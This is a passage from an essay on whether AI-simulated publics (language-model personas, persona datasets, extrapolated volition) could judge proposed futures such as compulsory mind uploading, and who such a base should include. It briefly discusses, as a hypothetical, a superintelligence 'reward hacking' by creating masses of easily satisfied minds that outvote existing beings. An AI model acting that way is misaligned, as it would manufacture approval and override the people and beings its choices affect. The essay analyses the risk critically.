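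The other five models made similar errors, averaging 23 to 31 points from the surveys, and none got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. GPT-6-sol was no closer than GPT-4.1-mini, a much older model. In an American version of the test, which compared personas with Pew surveys, GPT-6-sol's average error was 33 points. All the models ran with their reasoning mode turned off, so the results don't show whether they would do better with it on.

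### Deliberation and the sealed monologue

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, with three starting on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent received the whole discussion so far and added a few sentences. After each round, the agents privately chose a position again.

The discussions resembled reasonable debates. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed position by the end. Two other language models judged that most contributions were respectful and that the agents increasingly answered points others had raised. The average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion.

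To find out whether the debate caused the changes, the researchers ran a control they call a sealed monologue, in which the same agents went through the same three rounds but each received only its own earlier contributions. The groups ended up with nearly the same views. On climate strategy, an average of 5.95 of the six GPT-6-sol agents chose adaptation after a debate and 6.00 after a monologue. The largest difference was on environmental penalties, which an average of 2.50 agents favoured after a debate and 1.95 after a monologue. Other agents' contributions did have some effect within individual groups, where debate and monologue results differed by about a third of an agent more than the results of repeated monologues did. But in five of the six models, the researchers could rule out an average difference between debate and monologue of more than half an agent per group.

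This shows that exchanging arguments contributed little, but it doesn't prove that the agents reached bad conclusions, because a person can also change their mind by thinking alone. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to include the ways people argue with and influence each other, and placing several agents in a shared conversation doesn't ensure that.

The starting opinions often made little difference either. On six of the seven questions that the researchers could test this way, GPT-6-sol groups ended with similar opinions whether they began unanimous for one position, evenly split, or unanimous for the other. They tended to finish on the side most personas had preferred in the survey. If a group of agents that all began opposed to compulsory uploading ended up accepting it, that result might reflect the model more than the people the agents were supposed to represent.

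A one-line reminder of each agent's position, added to the prompt before its first turn, cut the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides from about half to 1% or less. In the other models, the share fell to between 1 and 27%. Discussions with the reminder scored as well as those without it on nearly every measure of quality. An evaluator who read only the transcripts could mistake either changing sides or keeping the same position for a sign of careful deliberation.

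### The Shin-Kori test

Jang and colleagues compared their simulated deliberations with a real one, the Korean reactor poll. They built 498 agents from survey records released by the poll's organisers, choosing records that matched the panel in age, sex and initial opinion. Each agent's prompt gave one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The agents answered the question, received short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those that chose a side.

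| | At the start | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel wanted to resume it. Their final support for resuming was 10 to 29 points too low. By the sampling formula, a random sample of 24 people would typically be off by about 10 points, and a sample of three by about 28. Asking a few dozen randomly chosen Koreans to go through the real process would therefore typically have given a better estimate than any of the simulations. Assuming that the panel would not change its mind would have been more accurate still, since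 its first and last figures differ by only 2.2 points.

The real panel's percentages stayed steady, but they leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% by the end. Support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% of all panel members to about 57%. The deliberation seems to have helped many people make up their minds without much changing the balance between the two sides. The simulations didn't reproduce this outcome, even when the agents could remain undecided.

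When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so a lack of information about the real decision doesn't explain their errors. Changing the plant's name to a fictional one did not bring any model more than two points closer to the real panel.

A further experiment tested how much an argument's apparent source affected the agents. Each agent received the same argument against its current position, presented in four ways. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was presented as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Real people also care who is speaking, but there was no matching human data to show whether these differences were realistic.

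The real panel had presentations, study materials and moderators, and could question experts, while the agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. Richer materials and fuller profiles might help, but several models were already far from the panel's opinion before receiving any information. When the researchers told the agents the real initial answers of the respondents they were simulating, the final shares came within 5 to 16 points of the panel's, mostly because the agents stayed on the side they were given.

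Jang and colleagues made the kind of comparison with a real panel that Leike considered most relevant, but they didn't test his design. They gave instructions to existing models, whereas Leike proposed training a model on recorded deliberations. Such training might teach the model how people respond to one another, but nobody has yet shown whether what it learned would carry over to new questions.

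### A more favourable European result

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports that a language model correctly predicted the direction of 84.3% of group differences in opinion surveys. The main model in the Korean study scored only 49 out of 110, but its task was quite different.

Imam trained an existing model on more than 12 million published sets of answers from about 40 countries. Each set showed how one group, such as women in a certain age band, had answered one survey question. The model predicts the answers of groups rather than acting as individual people. It receives a question, a group and a reference result, usually the answers for the whole country, and predicts how the group's answers will differ from that reference. If 60% of a country supports a policy, for example, the model only has to estimate how far above or below 60% support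 is among young women.

The 84.3% figure comes from 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise. A tie, meaning a prediction identical to the national result, counted as half right. These rules make a high score more likely than the Korean study's rules do, but they don't explain most of the gap between the two scores. Counting ties as half right in the Korean study would raise GPT-6-sol's score only to 49%, and the model did worse when the researchers looked only at larger differences.

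Imam's special training doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 79 to 83% without it when given the same information. A simple statistical model, which assumed that each group would differ from the national result as it usually had, scored 77%. The remaining possible explanations are the kind of question, the use of a national result, and the decision to ask for a group's answers directly instead of having agents play its members. The two studies can't separate these explanations, but familiar questions clearly help, since Imam's model got the direction right only 56% of the time on travel surveys outside the main sources of training data.

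Most of the model's accuracy in predicting percentages comes from the national result. On 278 questions that were not in its training data, an average of 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real ones. Assuming that every group answered like the whole country gave an error of 5.6%. This is an improvement, but the model starts with much of the information that the Korean agents had to supply themselves. Jang and colleagues also found that it can be easier to predict which of two groups is more in favor than to predict what share of each group is in favor. The reactor test included 21 comparisons between groups whose real answers differed by more than five points. The agents ordered the groups correctly in 17 to 21 of them, depending on which model ran the agents, but their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on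 average.

Imam founded the company that sells a simulation platform using this model. Other researchers can't fully check the result because Imam has not released the model or named the sources of its training data.

An evaluation of a proposed world would lack the most useful part of Imam's input, the reference figure. No survey has recorded what a country would think of compulsory uploading after long reflection, and that is what the evaluation is supposed to find. Imam's example of a planned metro closure shows how much the reference can matter. The model predicted that 11.8% of affected passengers would change their habits when its reference was a conventional estimate of 9.3%, and 45% when it had no reference. The closure has not happened, so the true figure is unknown.

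### Finding arguments and giving verdicts

The evidence better supports using simulated publics to find arguments. By the end of their debates, about three quarters of the GPT-6-sol agents had given reasons for both sides. Someone preparing a real panel on the upload plan could run many simulated discussions, remove duplicate arguments, and give the panel a list of possible objections. Panel members could easily dismiss weak ones. They should not see how many agents supported each side, since this could reintroduce the errors the real panel is meant to avoid.

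Even this use needs a better test. Jang and colleagues had records of people's opinions but not of their arguments, so they couldn't check whether the agents had found the reasons that matter to real people. Flattening makes it likely that a simulated discussion will miss some unusual reasons. Researchers could compare the arguments it produces with those recorded at a real deliberative poll, paying most attention to points that only one or two people raised. They should also try asking one model for arguments on both sides. The sealed monologues were at least as well justified as the debates, so a simulated public may not be necessary for this.

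The evidence does not support letting a simulated public decide. Jang and colleagues argue against replacing the public with simulated participants in policy decisions. A version of Leike's trained model might do better, but it would first have to predict what real panels would conclude on unfamiliar questions before they met, and do so more accurately than a survey of the panelists' initial opinions. Even then, the test would cover only a few days or weeks of deliberation, and it would not settle what authority the result should have.

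After a real panel has reached its conclusion, models like Imam's could have a smaller role, estimating how that conclusion differs among groups with too few members to measure reliably, such as the 24 people in the earlier example. But Imam's model was trained mostly on ordinary survey answers, and deliberation may change the differences between groups. Organisers could check the model's estimates by recruiting extra members from some of those groups and taking them through the same deliberation.

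## Simulating everyone alive

Recruiting extra people from small groups helps, but a sample still leaves out almost everyone. This hardly matters for estimating the world's opinion, since a random sample of 1,000 people is already accurate to within about three percentage points. The reason to simulate everyone must therefore be that each person has some claim to be included. Under the planner's proposal, an uncontacted tribe of 200 people would have to upload along with everyone else, yet a random sample of 100,000 people worldwide would have about one chance in 400 of including any of them.

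Yudkowsky chose all existing humans as the base for CEV, and Arbital defends the choice at length. Their arguments are about who should count if a superintelligence could model every living mind.

### The case for all existing humans

Arbital begins with the question of how someone who controls a superintelligence could avoid being a jerk. A builder who gives everyone a volcano lair because they are neat is not selfish, but still imposes on people who don't want one. Doing exactly what people ask for would let them hurt themselves with foolish wishes. Extrapolating only one's friends would impose their wishes on everybody else. Extrapolating everyone, and acting where they agree, is supposed to be the least domineering option left. Yudkowsky adds that the programmers are ordinary people who have done nothing to earn a larger vote than anyone else.

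People might also accept this base before they know what it will recommend. In Arbital's analogy, two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither. They could still agree to build an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, at least before they know its result. The analogy is imperfect because both physicists believe there is one correct mass, whereas two people who disagree about compulsory uploading may not be asking the same question. Arbital accepts that people probably don't all share the same underlying moral questions.

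The argument for early agreement doesn't require people's extrapolated judgments to agree. Suppose Alice and Bob expect theirs to differ, and Alice asks Carol to support counting only Alice's. Carol has no reason to agree unless she thinks Alice's judgments will be closer to her own than Bob's. Even then, she would do better to ask for her own to count. Everyone else Alice approaches is in Carol's position, so the proposal that can attract the most support is to count everyone's judgments.

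Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence but fear that a mistake of theirs would ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, and might listen only to advice that he would also want them to follow. They could not persuade him to extrapolate the judgment of Muslims alone, so they would tell him to extrapolate everyone's, and they should then do the same themselves. This reasoning works on people who fear their own errors, but not on people who are certain they are right and expect to win. Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by such people, then asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and says he doesn't know.

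The last part of the case for including everyone alive is that this group is a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), an option that people settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it too. Any narrower group invites an argument about why others are left out. The living also include everyone who could object, withdraw support from the project or try to stop it.

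### Equal weights and unequal power

Deciding whose judgments to include does not settle how much weight each should get. The commenter on the Arbital article who listed rival ways to weight people's judgments also imagined Bob, who would count every creature that engineers could plausibly extrapolate, and Evelyn, a mother of many children, who would give weight to future generations. The commenter doubted that any of these options stands out enough to stop supporters of the others from objecting.

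The commenter then uses the argument from cooperation against equal weights. If the purpose is to stop people from fighting over AI, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal weights would give nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved a reason to fight, because each would have far less influence than now. Equality is also not obviously the neutral choice. If someone who wanted to behave decently became dictator of the world tomorrow, people would justifiably object whether the dictator divided all resources equally or left them where they were. Someone replied by pointing to the article's new sections on including everyone, but doubted that they would satisfy the commenter.

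The size of this problem depends on what people want. Let e be how good a person thinks the outcome would be if everyone counted equally, a how good it would be if their own side won control, b how good it would be if their side lost, and p their chance of winning. Ignoring other costs, they have a reason to fight only if:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > e

In an invented example, set a at 100 and b at 0. A woman who mainly wants a long, healthy life among her friends might put e at 95, because an equal settlement would give her nearly everything she wants. She would fight only if her chance of winning were above 95%. A man who wants the entire world to live by his religion might put e at 10, so he would fight if his chance were above 10%. The commenter also makes this distinction, saying that rapid growth could satisfy people who want ordinary happy lives but not people with strong wishes about how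 the whole world turns out. If the man scored losing at −1,000 because it could mean a catastrophe, he would fight only if his chance of winning were above about 92%. The focal point is therefore most persuasive to people who think a race for control would be disastrous.

None of this shows that powerful people's judgments should count for more in evaluating a proposed world. A rich investor's influence is a reason to bargain with her, but not evidence that she would judge compulsory uploading better than her driver would. Weighting people's judgments by influence would help the organisers see who might obstruct the plan, which is useful but isn't what they set out to learn.

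### People without power

Arbital includes people who can neither object to a project nor help it, such as very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) whom doctors could bring back. Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people would seem more callous than ignoring those of the dead. The powerless will also live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the builders left them out, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

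The point about offence does not protect an uncontacted tribe, because the tribe has no relatives in a position to complain. A stronger reason to include its members is that they will have to live in the resulting world. Under the upload plan this reason is about as strong as it could be, since nobody may stay behind. But it is a moral reason, unrelated to who can withdraw support from the project. Once moral reasons can justify including people who have no power, someone has to explain why the same reasons don't apply to non-humans.

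### Leaving others out for now

Arbital's main reply is that people can correct the omission later. If animals do deserve a place in the base, and nearly all humans would conclude this after enough thought, then extrapolated humans will conclude it and add them. Including animals from the start would make a difference only if extrapolated humans wouldn't choose to include them, and on this view it would then probably be a mistake. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004 that a majority of extrapolated humans could "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" when the system next rewrote its own rules.

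The reply also covers the other omissions. A superintelligence might suspect that thinking beings exist far beyond Earth, but many of them could have wants as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive. The dead are harder to exclude, because their values would be fairly familiar and some of them contributed to the project, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. Arbital answers that the living can vote to include the physicist Leo Szilard if they think this would be fair, and that he cannot object if they don't.

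But the same argument supports a base made up only of the contributors. If including everyone else is right, the contributors' extrapolated selves will see that and do it, and if they wouldn't, the argument implies that including everyone was a mistake. Arbital concedes this. It also concedes that a second reply, that animals' extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible, applies to other people too. Some builders may fear that most of humanity would turn out to be selfish, which is one reason for the contributors' veto.

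The remaining reply is about fairness among humans. If the builders include animals in the base, they side with people who care a great deal about animals over people who don't, before anyone's views are counted. If they leave animals out, people who care about them can still use some of their own influence to protect them. A committed minority might be enough, because CEV counts strength of feeling and few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet their needs in other ways. Contributors can't use this reply to exclude other people, who could get angry and withdraw their support. Arbital places animals outside the focal point because they can't respond that way.

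This is a reasonable account of which agreement people might reach, but accepting it means giving up the claim that extrapolation will correct any mistake in the base. Whether the people in the base would admit others depends on how much they care about them. A company's founders might well vote to include their neighbours, but it is less certain that humanity would vote to include pigs.

The argument for widening the base later has a further weakness when organisers want a verdict on a single plan. CEV can revisit membership whenever it revises itself. An evaluation of the upload plan may happen only once, and if the verdict is favourable, builders may carry out the plan before anyone reconsiders who should have judged it. The organisers could partly avoid this problem by asking the extrapolated humans who else should count before showing them any proposal, then running the evaluation with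 the base they choose. The original members would still control admission, but they would decide before knowing which side the newcomers would take.

### Moret's case for all sentient beings

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret proposes extrapolating every sentient being, meaning every being whose experiences feel good or bad to it. This includes humans, many other animals and any sentient digital minds, with future beings added as they come into existence. His argument has five main premises.

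1. Designers can't avoid deciding whose wishes the AI will extrapolate, as Seth Baum had argued.
2. An AI will protect beings outside the base only as far as those inside it come to care about them.
3. That danger is a good enough reason to reject a base of men only, or one consisting of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI.
4. A being matters morally if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient, and this applies to many animals and to possible digital minds.
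5. Extrapolated humans are more likely to neglect such beings than a group of humans is to neglect other humans, and the neglect could cause far more suffering.

Moret uses the third premise to challenge the idea that the base can correct itself. He grants that men who knew more and had thought longer might give women's interests the same weight as their own, but says that hardly anyone would rely on this when they could simply include women. He thinks relying on humans to speak for animals is the same kind of gamble with worse odds. People generally care more about those who are close and similar to them, and they inflict immense suffering on farmed animals for the pleasure of eating them. If men had treated women as people treat factory-farmed chickens, a base of only men would look much more dangerous.

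Moret gives several reasons why the harm could be so large. Copying a digital mind might take far fewer resources than raising a human. Wild animals can suffer for generations without anyone acting to prolong it, whereas people resist, escape and improve their conditions. It may also be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is in pain. In the upload world, for example, someone might choose a simulated forest as their surroundings, and the software might model its deer in enough detail for them to feel fear. A base made up entirely of humans might then approve a world full of frightened deer because the people in it were happy.

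Moret's fourth premise supports giving the deer's suffering some weight, because the deer may be sentient, but it doesn't follow that a simulated deer should judge the plan. Moret would answer that interests get proper weight only if the beings who have them are in the base. But an evaluation could include a separate estimate of animal suffering, with a fixed weight or a limit that no plan may exceed. Someone would have to choose that weight, just as someone has to choose how much weight to give an extrapolated deer.

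### What an extrapolated animal would want

In Arbital's example of regrettable animal preferences, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world where the animals alive today become godlike rulers over other animals that suffer. A predator might also wish for a lot of killing.

Moret accepts that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want. He argues that the victims of any plan for suffering on a vast scale would also oppose it, and that their wish to escape agony is about as strong as a wish can be. If the base includes only humans, the victims depend on whichever humans happen to care. This argument answers the fear of predators well, but it relies on the victims' numbers as well as the strength of their wishes. The same numbers would make humans a small minority on every other question, including those in which animals have no evident interest, unless the combination rule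 limited each being's influence to matters that affect it.

The animal's judgment might also not be its own, because engineers who extrapolate a squirrel must first give it language, a concept of society and the ability to compare possible futures. Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either and would need enhancement too. But the cases differ considerably, because the official on the panel of five could say in advance which changes to herself she would trust, and a squirrel can't. The engineers would therefore decide what sort of person to make out of it, and a different choice could change its vote. The squirrel already has an interest in food, safety and freedom from pain, and an evaluation can take account of that without enhancing it.

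Moret claims that there are strong reasons for his proposal, but accepts that other reasons might outweigh them. An AI built to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to detect their pain, or a mistake might make it pursue the opposite of what they wanted. An AI that ignored such minds would have less reason to create them. He also worries that pushing to include animals' interests against determined opposition could cause a backlash that left animals worse off. These are problems for a superintelligence that acts on its conclusions. An evaluation that only reports a verdict leaves more room to experiment. For example, it could be run once with humans alone and once with animal interests included, to show where the results differ.

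### Infants, dementia and refusal

Even if the base includes only humans, some of them have few views to extrapolate from. A six-month-old has no opinion about society, and her later opinions will depend almost entirely on how she grows up. Yudkowsky fears that extrapolating an infant strictly on her own terms would produce a super-infant instead of an adult, because only her genes and her parents direct her towards adulthood. He considers whether humanity might require every mind to reach an acceptable starting state before choosing its own course, so that a six-year-old would first have to become an eighteen-year-old. He would leave that decision to the extrapolated majority, and he admits that some later civilisation might call this tyranny.

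Engineers could simulate the infant's childhood and ask the resulting adult about the upload plan, but they would have to choose which childhood to simulate. She may reject the plan if she grows up in a farming village, and find the question odd if she grows up among uploads. Letting her parents vote on her behalf avoids that choice, but it gives large families more weight, much as Evelyn wanted. It seems better to count the infant's interests, which are large because she would spend nearly her whole life in the new world, and to rely only on the judgments of people who already have them.

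Severe dementia raises the question of which version of a person to extrapolate. A man may have insisted all his life that body and soul belong together, but now cheerfully agree to whatever a nurse suggests. If engineers start from his present mind, they must supply much of the knowledge and reasoning, as they would for the infant. If they start from his old letters and his family's memories, they may recover his convictions, but the man who would undergo the upload is the present one, and the procedure might cure him. His earlier convictions are probably the better guide to his judgment, while his present fear or contentment belongs among his interests. The two may conflict, and the idea of extrapolation doesn't settle which should prevail.

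Other people will understand the proposal and still refuse to let anyone simulate them. Yudkowsky discusses only a general version of this objection, saying that the whole attempt should shut down harmlessly if the system predicts that humans would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. That doesn't help one woman who objects while her neighbours are all content to take part. Her extrapolated self might consent, but engineers would have to simulate her to find out, which she has refused to allow.

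Leaving such people out would respect their wishes but could distort the result, because people who object to simulation are likely to object to uploading too. Suppose that after extrapolation, 45 of every 100 people would approve the plan and 55 would reject it. If 20 of the 55 refuse to take part, the plan passes by 45 to 35, or 56%, even though most people would reject it. Counting every refusal as a vote against the plan would overstate the opposition, since some people refuse for privacy reasons. The organisers could let refusers study the proposal and answer for themselves, though their answers would come from less reflection than the simulated ones.

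### A record for every head

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, about as many as there are people alive. A language model can use each record as instructions for playing a character. The researchers built the collection to test chatbots, websites and other digital products on varied users, and they state that they did not design it to reconstruct identifiable people.

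Each record uses up to 1,290 categories, such as age bracket, region, interests and attitude to risk. For synthetic records, a program fills in the categories one at a time, so that each can depend on earlier ones. It chooses among the possible values of a category according to this rule:

probability of a value ∝ prior × adjustment × mask

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is how common the value is in the population, and the adjustment raises or lowers it to fit the categories already filled in. The mask is 1 if the combination is possible and 0 if it isn't. For a North American whose main language is English, the program makes native English much more likely, leaves basic English possible but rare, and rules out speaking no English.

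This procedure produces plausible people, but no synthetic record corresponds to a particular person. A nurse in Lagos could search all 8.3 billion records and might find several that matched her age, job and religion. She couldn't correct or withdraw any of them, and none would contain the conversation with her dying mother that decided what she thinks about leaving the body. The formula for a verdict needs a vᵢ(W) from every person in the base, but these 8.3 billion judgments belong to nobody in particular. The collection is in effect a very large synthetic sample, and its size doesn't correct errors that the personas share.

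It may not be a representative sample either. Li and colleagues released about a million of the records and selected the synthetic ones so that the whole set roughly matched published figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. Roughly matching each total doesn't guarantee the right combinations, such as the number of elderly women in rural Bolivia, let alone that the records accurately reflect those women's beliefs.

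The tests so far concern other questions. Li and colleagues gave agents one of ten behavioural traits or its opposite, and the agents acted accordingly in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%) across surveys, chats, websites and apps. This shows that a model usually follows its instructions, but a model told to play a cautious person can act cautiously without choosing what any actual cautious person would choose. The largest studies used about 1,000 personas per model, so nobody has yet simulated the full population. The researchers say human studies are still needed before anyone applies the results to real populations or important decisions.

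### Who leaves little data

About 600,000 of the released records come from real people, with names and contact details removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sources don't represent the world's population, and the set skews toward the people who are easiest to find.

| Source | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 | 53.9% |
| Stack Overflow survey of software developers | 113,120 | 18.9% |
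| Amazon product reviews | 97,915 | 16.3% |
| General Social Survey (United States) | 63,532 | 10.6% |
| PRISM, a study of people's opinions of AI chatbots | 1,487 | 0.2% |
| Volunteers | 355 | 0.1% |

More than half of these people were notable enough for an encyclopedia, and nearly a fifth answered a survey for programmers. The volunteers came through social media and university email lists. Many people with Wikipedia biographies are dead, so a set like this probably includes some of the people Arbital would leave out. Researchers would have nothing to collect about an infant, a subsistence farmer who has never been online or the uncontacted tribe. Li and colleagues leave a category blank when the source doesn't support an answer. But a language model simulating a person with many blanks has to fill them from its general training, so the people with the least data would be given the judgments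 most typical of the model.

Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. In 2023, Jan Leike put the price of dozens of hours of simulated deliberation at a dollar. At that rate, two dozen hours for each of 8.3 billion people would cost several billion dollars. Collecting the material is much harder. Giving everyone a two-hour interview like the ones behind the American digital twins would take 16.6 billion hours of people's time, in thousands of languages, some of which language models handle badly. It would also require everyone's consent, and interviewing the tribe would mean making contact, which its members have so far avoided. Even then, the evidence so far shows only that interviews help a model predict a person's present answers.

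Organisers who wanted to include everyone today could only approximate it. They could convene a random sample of the world's adults to deliberate, and let anyone outside the sample submit an objection that the panel must answer. Infants, people with severe dementia and uncontacted tribes would need advocates, who would argue for their interests without claiming to know their extrapolated judgments. Nobody would get a simulated vote, but the nurse in Lagos could put her own reasons to the panel, which she can't do through the 8.3 billion records.

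## Simulating the future inhabitants

Even a base that contained every living person would leave out most of the people a proposed world affects. The upload plan takes thirty years, and the society it creates might last for thousands. Minds that began their lives there would eventually far outnumber the people who moved there from Earth. Coherent extrapolated volition counts only humans who exist now and relies on them to admit others later, as it does with animals. An evaluation could instead simulate the people who would live in the proposed world and ask them what they think of it.

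### Why ask them

The inhabitants bear the consequences of the choice. Many democratic theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have some say in it, and few decisions affect people more than the choice of the world where they will spend their whole lives. A living reviewer who expects to die before the upload is complete can approve it without risk to herself.

Inhabitants would also know things that outsiders have to guess. The interracial couples who would have disgusted Yudkowsky's American of 1800 could have told him what their marriages were like. An upload would know whether a simulated meal satisfies her, whether she is lonely, and whether the company that runs her simulated environment responds to complaints. Sobel questions whether an outside adviser can know what such a life is like. That doubt doesn't apply to someone who grew up in the simulation, although she would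 have just as much trouble imagining life in a body.

Simulating a future inhabitant is harder than building a digital twin, because nobody can interview a person who doesn't exist. Engineers would have to work out her character from a description of her world, and the planner writes that description. Even if the simulated inhabitant answered exactly as the real one would, her approval would still be hard to interpret.

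### How a plan produces its own supporters

The plan determines who the inhabitants are and what they value, so it partly determines whether they approve of it. It can do this by changing which people come to exist, changing people who already exist, or creating minds whose design makes them approve. Arbital uses this problem to explain why designers can't simply have an AI predict what civilisations would think in a thousand years. The AI's actions would affect the answer, and even if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while altering their brains.

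Who comes to exist depends on small differences in timing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under the alternative. In one of Parfit's cases, a society uses up its resources, lives a little better for a while, and leaves its distant descendants much worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. Those descendants have lives worth living, and they would never have been born if the society had been more careful, so the policy isn't worse for any of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Moret observes that almost all of a superintelligence's actions would likewise change the number and kinds of beings that exist afterwards.

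Ines, a hypothetical inhabitant, begins her life in the upload world sixty years after the plan starts. If the organisers ask whether she is glad that it went ahead, she says yes, because otherwise she would not exist. She is sincere and nobody has tampered with her, but her answer shows only that she finds her life worth living, which people in any tolerable world could say. The people who would have lived in her place, perhaps much better, have no say. Parfit, who didn't conclude that the wasteful policy was acceptable, suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. That comparison requires a measure of how well people live in each world, which Ines's answer doesn't provide.

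People who already exist may change their preferences to suit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it shifts to fit what a person can have, without the person intending it. The title refers to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose the plan uploads a farmer called Tomas against his will. He misses farming for a year, but twenty years later he says he never cared much for it.

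Tomas may have learned something, since he has now tried both lives. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning, and also from deliberately changing one's own wants. One clue is whether the old preference returns when the old option does. A fox that only adapted will probably want the grapes again if someone lowers the branch, but a person who moved to the city and found it suited him will tend to stay even when he could go back. The upload plan makes this clue unavailable, because nobody can return to a body.

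Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a historical example of belief changing under pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy in the nineteenth century, and the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval is sincere and may well be right, since a belief that began under pressure can still be true. But it is weak evidence that the government was justified, because opposite pressure might have produced equally sincere support for polygamy.

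Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe minds that never had any other preference to give up. Future designers could make digital minds that never complain and that willingly do, and even enjoy, servitude that might still be bad. In the upload world, such minds might maintain the software on which everyone else runs. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that societies often stopped mistreating people because those people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Minds designed to be content wouldn't do this, even if they, unlike chickens, were able to. Their approval can't show whether their servitude is bad, because their designers would have obtained the same approval in either case. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters may still be correct that servants who truly enjoy their work have nothing to protest about, but that would have to be established without relying on the servants'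 approval.

A defender of the inhabitants might answer that everyone's values are shaped by their circumstances. Forethought makes this point about the present. The history that produced modern Western values also produced the people who now judge those values better than older ones, so their verdict is unsurprising. The defender could then ask why opinions shaped by that history should count for more than opinions shaped by the upload world. The best answer is that present people's opinions don't depend on the plan. People today may be attached to their bodies only because they have always had them, and this may be a prejudice, but the planner didn't give it to them. The inhabitants' values do change with the plan, so a bad plan can look good to the people living under it.

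### Two worlds and their approval rates

Suppose the planner offers two worlds. World A ends poverty and most disease, and people keep their bodies and still quarrel over land and inheritance. World B is the compulsory upload world, where schools teach every child to think of bodies as an old illness. After extrapolation, 60% of people alive today approve of A, as do 80% of the people who would live there. Only 20% of people alive today approve of B, but 99% of the people who would live there do.

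B wins if the organisers rank worlds by their inhabitants' approval. But a planner could raise A's approval from 80% to 99% without improving anyone's life. Suppose A has 100 inhabitants, of whom 20 object. The planner could encourage different families to form, so that people with more contented temperaments are born in place of 19 of the objectors. It could keep the same people and remove every reminder of the alternatives until 19 of the objectors stop minding. Or it could leave all 100 as they are and add 1,900 minds designed to approve. Then 1,980 of the 2,000 inhabitants (99%) approve, but the original 20 objectors are as unhappy as before.

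Moret calls this sort of result reward hacking. He considers a superintelligence that tries to satisfy everyone it expects to exist after it acts. It could create so many digital minds with simple, easily satisfied wishes that those wishes outweighed the wishes of all living humans and animals, even if nobody else valued what the new minds wanted.

The planner needn't intend any of this. If it generates thousands of worlds at random and the organisers keep the ones with the highest approval, the organisers will tend to select worlds whose inhabitants are easy to please.

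The two approval rates also lack a common scale. Suppose for simplicity that everyone in a world lives equally well, and let q(W) be how well they live by some outside measure. Let sᵢ be the lowest level that inhabitant i would find acceptable. Then:

inhabitants' approval of W = share of inhabitants for whom sᵢ ≤ q(W)

If life in world A rates 70 out of 100 and 80% of its inhabitants would accept 70 or less, A gets 80% approval. If life in world B rates only 40 but 99% of its inhabitants would accept 40 or less, B gets 99% approval. The percentages could be the same if life in B rated 95, so they don't show which world is better. Asking inhabitants for scores wouldn't solve the problem, because an inhabitant of B might give 9 out of 10 to a life that an inhabitant of A would give 3. An outside measure would solve it, but organisers who had one would have little need to ask for approval.

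The figures for living people are easier to compare because the same people judged both worlds. Those people may be wrong about B, but the drop from 60% to 20% can't come from a change in who was answering.

### Counting newcomers only when they exist

Moret's own remedy is to add beings to the base only once they exist. The existing members therefore decide which minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will have a say. Moret expects the existing members to know better than to let many minds with worthless preferences determine the future. But a religious group among them that wanted more influence could still press for the creation of many minds that shared its faith.

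The remedy suits an AI that keeps revising its course, since miserable newcomers could make it stop. It is less help to an organiser who must judge the upload plan beforehand, because no inhabitants exist yet and only people already living would decide. The inhabitants' later objections would matter only if the plan could still be reversed.

### Counting complaints but not approval

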